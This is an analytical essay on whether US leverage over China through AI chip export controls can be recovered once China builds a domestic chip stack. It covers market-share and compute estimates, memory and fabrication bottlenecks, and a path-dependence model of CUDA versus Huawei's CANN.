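# Can Leverage over AI Chips Be Recovered Once a Sanctioned Country Builds Its Own?

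## Compute governance and what it means for its window to close

Compute governance means influencing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling, monitoring or setting conditions on the chips and data centres it needs. "Compute" is short for computing power. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and running it for millions of users takes more, so whoever decides where the chips go has some say over who builds such models and on what terms. Since October 2022 the United States has used this influence against China by restricting sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies. China's government and companies have been building their own. Whether the United States could regain its influence after they succeed, by selling again or in some other way, depends on several questions that people debating export controls tend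 to treat as one.

### Why chips are governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave the first full statement of why compute governance can work. An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Once data or an algorithm is public, anyone can easily copy it; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Compute is detectable because chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, such as the one Amazon had announced around the time the paper came out, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling and needs a large industrial building with permits and a power connection. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up how many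 operations each performs per second. A regulator can therefore write a rule with a numerical threshold and check whether people comply.

This is useful mainly because very few firms make the chips. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes a supply chain in which a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

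Sastry and colleagues' own paper includes the main objection, that denying Chinese buyers AI chips gives them a stronger economic reason to build a supply chain with no American involvement. They thought building one would be extremely hard, but that over time the effort could create a "wholly separate supply chain" and so reduce the ability to govern AI through compute.

A separate Chinese chip supply chain would take away the American government's power to exclude, because it cannot withhold a chip that a Chinese firm designed and a Chinese plant made. Compute would remain detectable and quantifiable, since a data centre full of Chinese chips still needs megawatts of power and shows up in satellite images, and the chips' speed can still be measured. Concentration in the world market doesn't determine how much leverage remains. TSMC could go on making nearly all of the world's best chips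 while Chinese buyers use worse ones, and leverage would depend on how well those buyers manage with them.

### What a domestic stack consists of, and what the United States has restricted

Getting by requires a domestic stack, meaning a country's own version of each of these layers:

- Design: engineers lay out the chip's circuits with specialised software, as Nvidia does for its processors and Huawei for its Ascend line, the best-known Chinese alternative.
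- Manufacturing: a plant such as TSMC's, or those of its Chinese counterpart SMIC, turns the design into working silicon.
- Memory: stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.
- Equipment: the plants need lithography machines, and also tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material a few atoms thick.
- Software: programmers reach the chip through a layer of code libraries and tools, which for Nvidia's chips is CUDA and for Huawei's Ascend chips is CANN.

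Progress on one layer does not guarantee progress on the next. A firm can have a good design but no way to manufacture it in quantity, or plenty of processors but too little memory for them.

American controls have spread across most of these layers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, barred sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by cutting the speed of the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, just under the limit, and in 2023 BIS rewrote the limit to cover those chips. In 2024 it added HBM. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the think tank CSIS, traces how the controls moved from chips to the tools that make them and then to the components of those tools. Since then policy has both loosened and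 tightened. The Trump administration approved sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China, in August 2025 and opened a path for the stronger H200 in January 2026, although *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that very few had arrived. A rule on remote access, which means renting computing power without owning the chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

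### Three powers that share the name "leverage"

Leverage is a supplier's ability to change another party's conduct by granting supply, withholding it or attaching conditions to it. The term covers at least three different powers, which require different things of the other party.

Slowing a rival does not require its agreement. The 2022 ban simply left Chinese firms with fewer good chips. Although sceptical of compute governance in general, Ball (2025) judged in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the controls had "worked reasonably well" and seemed to have blunted China's ability to maintain a frontier AI ecosystem. The power to slow a rival lasts for as long as the rival would have noticeably more compute with foreign supply than without it.

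Bargaining requires a counterpart who wants the goods enough to give something up for them. In 2025 BIS told American makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after the Chinese government agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to US firms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, records the exchange. (The Chinese government was using leverage of its own here, and it is not obvious who got the better of the deal.)

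Attaching safety conditions is the most demanding of the three, because the buyer has to accept chips that carry the conditions and then keep using them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes such an arrangement, called a Secure Chips Agreement and modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, restrictions on advanced chips could loosen for a country whose assurances others can verify. The H200 sales already carry a condition of a sort. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. But the laboratory checks only that the chips stay within the permitted technical limits, not how the buyer later uses them.

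These powers need not run out together. After the US government approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about the chip while reportedly pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which some experts consider the main obstacle to producing Huawei's Ascend chips. Taken at face value, this means that offering finished chips no longer gave the US much influence in Beijing, and that any safety condition on those chips would have had little effect because few would be sold. Withholding HBM still hurt China, however, and offering it might still have won concessions. But the Congressional Research Service briefing that describes these events also suggests that the security complaints may have been a way of pressing for access to better chips. Even so, American leverage at that moment is hard to describe as simply present or absent.

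The order can also be reversed. A country might need 100 units of compute a year and be able to make 95 of them at home, at one and a half times the price of imports. A ban on foreign chips would leave it five units short and make it pay more for the rest, which would hardly slow it down. But if its government let firms buy what they liked, many would still choose the cheaper imports, and a supplier could build a safety mechanism into every chip it sold them. The mechanism couldn't be too burdensome, because buyers would switch to domestic chips once the burden outweighed the savings.

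A window is the period in which leverage is large enough to achieve a given aim, so each aim has its own window. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the window for hardware-level governance as narrowing, a claim about what governments can build into chips and verify. That window could be narrowing while the power to slow a rival remains considerable, or not narrowing even after that power has gone.

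### The claim that the loss is permanent

Ball makes the strongest pessimistic case. Ball argues that each further measure, including any governance feature built into the chips themselves, gives adversary countries more reason to develop an alternative computing ecosystem. Ball considers that ecosystem inevitable and says that once it is in place, compute governance "as a foreign policy tool is no longer viable".

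If this is right, selling chips to China again to restore dependence would be a waste of effort, and any safety mechanism that relied on American supply would have to be in Chinese data centres before the changeover.

But a domestic stack could be "in place" and still be small, expensive, or two generations behind, and in each case the supplier would still have something to offer. Ball seems to mean something more demanding, since elsewhere in the same passage the condition is that China develops its own leading-edge semiconductor industry. That leaves many years between the first usable Chinese chip and the point at which the claim applies, and most of the policy decisions fall in those years.

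Ball writes that the controls appear to have made China redouble its investment in chips, which is plausible. But in 2014, eight years before the ban, the Chinese government had already announced its aim of a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. Hysteresis, in economics, is an effect that outlasts its cause. Here it would mean that customers driven away by the ban stayed away after it ended. To the extent that Chinese industrial policy drove customers away instead, ending the ban would not remove the cause, so their staying away would not be evidence of hysteresis.

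Barnett's paper usefully treats permanence as a matter of degree. It considers the broader question of whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide they must, and grades each way of losing that ability as reversible, difficult to reverse or almost impossible to reverse. It grades states' refusal to accept international verification as reversible, losing track of new chip production as difficult to reverse, and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. These grades are one researcher's judgements, and the paper gives no test that would prove them wrong. For chip sales, such tests are possible, because "the loss is irreversible" can mean any of three things that evidence could count against.

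The window closing can mean that users would not return at any realistic price. They have rewritten their code for CANN and retrained their engineers, and no discount could cover their switching cost, the one-time cost of moving to another system. This is false if a supplier could profitably offer a price or performance advantage that does cover it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) already gives some reason to doubt this. It presents the November rule as a way to stop buyers getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries, which would be unnecessary if they no longer wanted to rent the chips.

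A closed window can also mean that the users' own government would not let them return to foreign chips. Engineers' preferences hardly matter in this case, because a customs order or a procurement rule is enough to keep the chips out. Another order can let them back in the following month, but a foreign supplier cannot obtain it by cutting prices. Price cuts may even make it less likely, since a government protecting a young industry worries about cheap imports.

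The remaining possibility is that users would return once permitted, but too late to matter. What counts as too late depends on the aim. Sales that resume in ten years might greatly increase Nvidia's revenue, but they would not help a government that wanted chips to report their location before anyone trained a certain class of model.

Any one of these is enough to make the loss permanent in practice, so recovery requires all three to be false. They are also hard to tell apart from outside. The order book would be empty whether users had moved on, Beijing had forbidden the purchase, or American licensing was so slow that nobody bothered to apply.

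Even strong chip sales would not show that leverage had returned. If a buyer has no alternative, a supplier's threat to cut it off puts all its compute at risk. If the buyer has kept its domestic plants running and could get 80% of its compute from them, the same threat puts only the other 20% at risk. Some former customers may well return with domestic plants still running.

### The order of the judgement

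The first step is to measure how much foreign computing the country still uses, including rented and smuggled chips as well as bought ones, and to identify which layers of its own stack are holding it back. Without this information, we can't tell how much leverage remains. The second step is to test for lock-in, which occurs when a technology's existing users, code and equipment keep new users choosing it even when they would otherwise prefer a rival. A country can buy few foreign chips and still write most of its software for them, and it could later buy many foreign chips while writing most of its software for its own.

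Once we know how strong lock-in is, we can estimate how large a discount or performance gap would make switching back worthwhile, and whether anyone would offer it. That estimate matters only if the buyer's government permits the purchase, so we next need to consider its likely response, including the possibility that a better offer makes it refuse more firmly. We then need to test this reasoning against real cases. The H20 and H200 sales are the closest test, and older embargoes are useful because we know how they ended. After that, it makes sense to set a date for each power and work back from those dates to when a safety mechanism would have to be ready to ship.

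## Measuring how much foreign computing China still needs

Leverage depends on how much computing China would lose if foreign supply stopped. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, a Straits Times report by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), gives four relevant figures from November 2026. According to Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, Nvidia held 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. According to Benjamin Ho of the investment bank Maybank, SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips. These figures measure a share of sales, a share of computing, factory use and waiting time, so it takes some work to estimate the loss from them.

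### What the market shares count

The 55% figure comes from the market research firm IDC. Companies shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of them, Chinese firms 1.65 million and the American firm AMD about 160,000. Among the Chinese firms, Huawei shipped 812,000 cards and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

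That share is already out of date. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports IDC's count for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and held 34% of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier.

The brokerage Bernstein gets quite different numbers. It put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and forecast about 8% for 2026, with Huawei at 50%, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In a market of 4 million cards, 8% is 320,000, and on IDC's count Nvidia had shipped twice that by the end of June. Either the forecast was badly wrong or Bernstein was counting something other than cards, such as revenue. IDC and Bernstein already disagreed about 2025, which seems to me to make the second explanation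 more likely.

Statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can fit this picture. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, which is compatible with either firm's later numbers because it describes an earlier period. His complaint that the controls forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion is harder to reconcile with 678,000 cards in six months. But that claim is about money Nvidia could have earned, and it could hold if most of the cards still reaching China are cheap. It also leaves out Beijing's part in the loss. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists the Chinese government's promotion of local chips and its requirement that firms get approval for imports alongside the American restrictions.

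Whichever count is right, market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency. If Nvidia had shipped nothing in the first half of 2026 and other suppliers had shipped no more than they did, Chinese makers would have had nearly the whole market, but the country would have had a third fewer new chips. Forecasts like the one in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* could therefore come true during a severe shortage.

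### Converting chips into one unit

Counting cards also gives weak and strong chips equal weight. Analysts correct for this by converting each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, at about 1,000 trillion, so the Ascend 950 counts as 0.5 H100e. The counts in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to tally every chip available to Chinese firms, imply about 0.77 for Huawei's older but larger Ascend 910C and 0.15 for Nvidia's H20. Nvidia's B200 comes to about 2.5.

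IDC does not say which products make up Nvidia's 678,000 cards. They would add about 0.1 million H100e if all were H20s and 1.7 million if all were B200s. Huawei's 572,000 cards add between 0.29 and 0.44 million H100e, depending on the mix, so Nvidia could have supplied anywhere from a quarter to nearly six times as much computing as Huawei.

The same problem affects global comparisons. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026 and take about 13% of the global market. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which makes most of those chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts how Huang made a version of this mistake on a podcast, arguing that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream"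 chips and could simply use four or ten times as many. Ten times as many AI chips would need roughly ten times as much high-bandwidth memory, which is what China lacks most.

H100e is also flawed, because it measures only arithmetic speed, whereas answering users' queries often depends more on how fast memory can feed the processor. The H20 scores low in H100e but may beat the H100 at answering queries. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory roughly matches the H100 on memory bandwidth, which may be why some analysts call the 950 comparable to Nvidia's H200. But Huawei's less mature software probably leaves more of the chip's speed unused, so H100e may overstate Huawei's chips in that respect.

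### Dependence layer by layer

Nvidia is the chip designer China most needs to replace, and its lead is widening. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and it expects the gap to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. The first Ascend likely to approach Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, is the 970, due in late 2028. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei plans no chip that matches even Nvidia's older H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Chinese firms may never have a domestic chip that matches Nvidia's newest in the same year, but they don't need one for much of their work, because a large number of adequate chips can serve users well enough.

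Ho's 98% figure concerns fabrication, but it is less informative than it looks because SMIC makes phone processors as well as AI chips, and the figure does not separate them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. In its baseline, Huawei's Ascend AI chips need at most 20,000 a month. Full factories alone therefore don't explain the shortage of AI chips.

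SMIC's bigger handicap is quality. Its best process in mass production packs 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips use. An essay published by the Asia Society puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process at 40 to 50% above TSMC's and its yield, the share of chips that work, at about a third of TSMC's. Both figures are presented as second-hand ("estimated", "reportedly"). A third of the yield would by itself triple the cost of a working chip, so the 40 to 50% can't also describe that cost. If it refers to wafers, a working chip would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's. Yields can change, however, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* cites a Financial Times report from early 2025 that yields on the Ascend line had doubled from 20% to 40%. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese lithography machines good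 enough to close the density gap until after 2030.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. The Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are the suppliers to replace, and Huawei has been living off a stockpile. Chinese firms accumulated roughly 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for the year breaks down by memory source:

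- 750,000 use slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese plants can probably supply.
- 430,000 use HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

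Chinese HBM production is rising steeply, though. On the SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT starts 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could then make just under 1 million H100e a year. Under optimistic assumptions about new plants, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI stresses that this would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's output, which matters for a race between the two countries. But China's dependence on foreign computing is measured against what Chinese firms want to use, and 12 million a year would be several times everything they have now. This puts the replacement date for memory between 2028 and 2030 if the plants are built on schedule, and later if Chinese demand grows as fast as supply.

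China's dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment is harder to capture in one number. ASML's lithography machines are the hardest item to replace, and a domestic alternative is unlikely before 2030. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply other critical tools. Existing machines also need maintenance, and Rhodium Group noted in early 2025 that Dutch and Japanese firms were still servicing theirs in Chinese plants after American engineers had left. Dependence may be rising in packaging, where Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's weaker transistors by stacking chips vertically. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of the bonding machines this requires, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, though some of that increase could be stockpiling. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a rival machine in March 2026, so China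 could stop needing foreign bonding machines sooner than foreign lithography machines.

Rented computing is China's most immediate dependence on foreign supply, because the chips are abroad and their owners can cut off access. ChinaTalk's central estimate of this rented capacity is about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.8 million, much of it in South-East Asia. Before Washington's November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress projected about 1 million at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million equals nearly two years of China's entire chip output at the 2026 rate. ChinaTalk doubts that distant data centres are much use for large-scale training. But at least one large developer was counting on them. Tencent's president said after the rule that losing access could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model.

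### The share met at home

These estimates are enough for a rough calculation of self-sufficiency.

1. Huawei's chips: 1.07 million Ascend 950s at 0.505 H100e each come to 0.54 million, and 430,000 Ascend 910Cs at 0.77 come to 0.33 million. The total is 0.87 million, close to Epoch AI's own 0.88 million.
2. Other Chinese chips: taking Huawei's 1.5 million from DIGITIMES's 2.123 million leaves 623,000. ChinaTalk counts a million chips from the four largest of these other makers, worth 0.167 H100e each on average. At that rate the 623,000 add 0.10 million, and Chinese output in 2026 comes to about 0.98 million.
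3. Imports: doubling IDC's half-year count gives 1.36 million Nvidia cards. Since few H200s had arrived by July, the table treats them all as H20s, worth 0.20 million.
4. Smuggling: the table assumes that smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as ChinaTalk estimates for 2025, 0.31 million.

| Source (million H100e) | Stock, about end of 2025 | Added in 2026 | Stock, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.88 |
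| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | about 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.84 | 1.49 | 4.3 |
| Chinese share | 32% | 66% | 44% |

The first column is ChinaTalk's tally, and the final rental figure is the Institute for Progress's projection. Leaving out smuggled and rented chips would raise the Chinese share at the end of 2026 from 44% to 74%, so counting only legal sales can make the country look nearly independent.

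The inputs are uncertain. If all the errors ran in the same direction, ChinaTalk's own ranges would allow a Chinese share anywhere from 13% to 48% at the end of 2025. A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million H100e by estimating demand, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the total depends on an assumed usage rate. The article estimates a minimum need of about 558,000 H100e, then assumes that Chinese firms use 20% of their fleet at any time. If they used 30%, the total would be under 1.9 million.

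The amount of smuggling is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews a researcher who says nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden.

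Still, the final share of 44% changes only modestly under other assumptions. It falls to 42% with Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, to 41% if Huawei merely doubles its first-half shipments instead of reaching 1.5 million, and to 37% if a quarter of Nvidia's cards were B200s. Wang's 30% for overseas data centres looks high beside the 23% in the table, but Wang was speaking in November. Huawei had to ship more than 900,000 of its 1.5 million chips in the second half of the year, and many of those were probably not yet running when Wang spoke.

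Chinese chips, then, probably provide about two-fifths of the computing that Chinese firms use. More than that would survive a cut-off at first, because chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working, whoever made them. The immediate loss would be the rented 23%. The rest of the damage would come from slower growth in supply. Without foreign memory, Huawei's 2026 output would have been about 0.50 million H100e instead of 0.87 million. If the other Chinese makers used only domestic memory, which is a generous assumption, China could have added about 0.6 million H100e in total that year instead of 1.49 million. A complete cut-off would therefore have removed roughly a quarter of the computing in use and three-fifths of the year's growth.

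### Shortage and preference

These figures measure what Chinese firms use, but the firms want more computing than they can get. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier daily level because its servers were overwhelmed. If the 1.8 million H100e that Chinese firms were expected to rent in 2027 counts as current demand, Chinese chips meet only about 31% of it.

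A shortage also makes sales figures a bad guide to what buyers prefer. The year-long wait Ho describes could mean DeepSeek likes Huawei's chips or has nothing else to buy. Falling Nvidia sales could likewise reflect weaker demand or the restrictions both governments impose. In early November, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Those chips alone would have added about 0.6 million H100e, well over half of China's output for the year.

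Smuggling and the choices of leading developers are better evidence of preference. Buyers of smuggled chips take legal risks and give up Nvidia's technical support. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work even after domestic chips had passed half the market. But a developer may keep choosing Nvidia because its chips are faster or because the developer's engineers have spent years writing code for them, and only the second reason could one day keep developers on Huawei's chips instead.

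## Testing for lock-in in software and developer communities

Economists have a simple model of when the code and habits built up around a technology become enough to determine which technology wins a market. The model is relevant both to CUDA's current hold on Chinese developers and to any hold CANN may gain.

### How a market tips

The model is best known from a 1989 article by the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already set it out step by step. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. Each user's old machine wears out at a moment that an observer can't predict, and the user must then pick A or B and keep it. Half the users, type R, like A better, and the other half, type S, like B better. Everyone also gains from earlier users' choices, since a popular technology attracts improvements,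 tools and experienced people. If n_A and n_B users have already chosen each technology, a newcomer gets:

| | From choosing A | From choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S user | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, b_S is larger than a_S, and r and s are the benefit that each earlier adopter adds.

At first newcomers follow their own tastes, and the lead wanders like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. But an R user defects to B once b_R + r·n_B is larger than a_R + r·n_A, which rearranges to:

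n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

R users switch to B once its lead exceeds their preference for A divided by the benefit per extra adopter. Both types then choose B, so every newcomer adds to its lead and the market has tipped. A wins in the same way if its lead passes (b_S − a_S) / s. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement, treats the two thresholds as absorbing barriers, meaning a random walk that reaches either one never leaves. With an endless stream of newcomers, the lead is certain to reach one of them.

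Arthur concluded that a small tax or subsidy cannot undo lock-in, because the winning technology's advantage keeps growing. A large enough subsidy could, but the amount needed rises with each new adopter.

Arthur thought lock-in arises less often from chance than from changing conditions. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, users and equipment have adapted to it. The paper's examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. The model represents this as a finite run of one type of user followed by an endless run of the other. An export ban that is later relaxed would produce a similar sequence, with developers who choose Ascend because they can't get Nvidia chips followed by developers who can.

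### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that some developers value CUDA 30 units more than CANN before counting anyone else's choices, and that each 1,000 extra projects on a platform add 0.5 units to its value. These developers switch to CANN when its lead in projects is worth more than 30 units. Since 30 divided by 0.5 is 60, the market tips at a lead of 60,000 projects.

If Washington then relaxes its controls and developers expect the change to last, secure access raises their preference for CUDA to 50 units and the threshold to 100,000 projects. If Ascend leads by 80,000 projects, its lead is worth 40 units, and developers who prefer CUDA return to it. If Ascend leads by 120,000, its lead is worth 60 units, and they stay with Ascend. A lead of 80,000 was enough to tip the market under the ban, so lock-in can be reversed if conditions change early enough.

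Even if the contest reopens, CUDA is unlikely to win it. Suppose the other half of developers prefer Ascend by 20 units regardless of US policy, so that CUDA needs a lead of 40,000 projects to win them over. Starting 80,000 behind, CUDA must make a net gain of 120,000 projects before Ascend makes a net gain of 20,000. If each newcomer is equally likely to be of either type, CUDA's chance of taking the market is 20,000 in 140,000, or one in seven. Either outcome would also take an average of 2.4 billion new projects, far too many for chance alone to settle the contest in practice.

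A modest preference among new developers has far more effect. If 60% of them preferred CUDA, it would gain 20 projects relative to Ascend for every 100 started, and would almost certainly win after about 600,000 new projects. So with leads this large, the outcome depends mainly on what new developers prefer, which a government can influence through university courses, grants and procurement.

### The dispute over keyboards

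The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made famous among economists. The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys in the early 1870s to stop the metal type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 machines with this layout, and rival makers were introducing mechanisms that did not jam. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers designed it for the QWERTY layout.

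David identifies three conditions that locked the industry into a keyboard layout he calls "the *wrong* system". A keyboard was useful only with a typist who knew it, the whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined, and typists were expensive to retrain. CUDA meets all three conditions, with engineers in place of typists. David also notes that the cost of retraining typists was rising while the cost of rearranging keys was falling, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists.

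The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed almost all of this in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout. David had relied on a wartime US Navy study in which the gains from Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. According to a copy of their text on Yarchive, August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, was the officer who oversaw that study.

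Liebowitz and Margolis also object more broadly that harmful lock-in should be rare. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they accept that early choices often shape later ones, and that people sometimes regret choices that were sensible given what they knew. They doubt that people often stay stuck with something they know to be worse and could feasibly replace, because someone could make money by organising the change. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and B gives only 4, so A takes the market even though B would be better once enough people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that an owner of B who expected 100 adopters could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, against 1,450 for an owner of A. They also describe how Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly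 two years, until VHS machines, whose tapes ran longer, went on sale in the summer of 1977 and began outselling it within months.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that the critics had conflated path dependence with inefficiency. A process is path dependent if its history keeps affecting its outcome, whether or not that outcome is inefficient. This is a good reply, but it makes the keyboard story less striking. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, weaken the story further by arguing that QWERTY was close to the best layout for the machine of 1873. They cite a test on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, which counted how often consecutive letters sat on neighbouring type bars and so risked a jam. This happened 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

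Most of the argument about inefficiency doesn't matter for leverage over chips, because a developer locked into CANN is hard for an American supplier to reach whether or not CANN is the worse system. The point about owners still applies. Arthur's model assumes that the technologies are open to all and that nobody manipulates their price, and the 1983 paper explicitly excludes proprietary methods. Nvidia owns CUDA, and Huawei controls Ascend's development even though it has opened CANN's code. Either company can pay developers to switch, and Beijing can coordinate a move that no single firm would make alone.

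### What has run on Chinese chips

Developers use AI chips for three main jobs. Pre-training builds a model from huge amounts of data, post-training refines its behaviour, and inference runs the finished model for users. Pre-training is the hardest to move to a new platform, because thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks and one fault can hold up all of them.

In 2024 even weakened American chips kept Chinese code tied to Nvidia. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the published training scripts for Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on the H20, one of Nvidia's weakened chips. The scripts used NCCL, a library for passing data between chips that works only on Nvidia's. Anyone running the same training on Huawei's Ascend chips would have had to replace that part of the code.

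DeepSeek has since made the best-documented attempt to switch. In early 2025 a smaller version of its R1 model was running on Huawei's Ascend chips, but DeepSeek had trained R1 itself on Nvidia's, according to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*. Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply* relays a Financial Times report that Huawei's platform did not work well for DeepSeek in a more ambitious attempt that year. DeepSeek never publicly explained the trouble. Tom's Hardware suggests that the company may have begun working with CANN only that spring and not had time to port its programs from CUDA.

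By June 2026, a growing number of laboratories were moving earlier phases of training onto Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026), which listed five models trained on them. The list includes GLM-Image, LongCat-2.0-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the amount of training done on Chinese chips varies. A Huawei-led team handled post-training for the DeepSeek model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team adjusted all of the model's parameters on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to about 770 H100s. The result shows that the software works on a very large model, but it is little evidence of how the software would perform on clusters of tens of thousands of chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng,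 2026) reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were still struggling with training.

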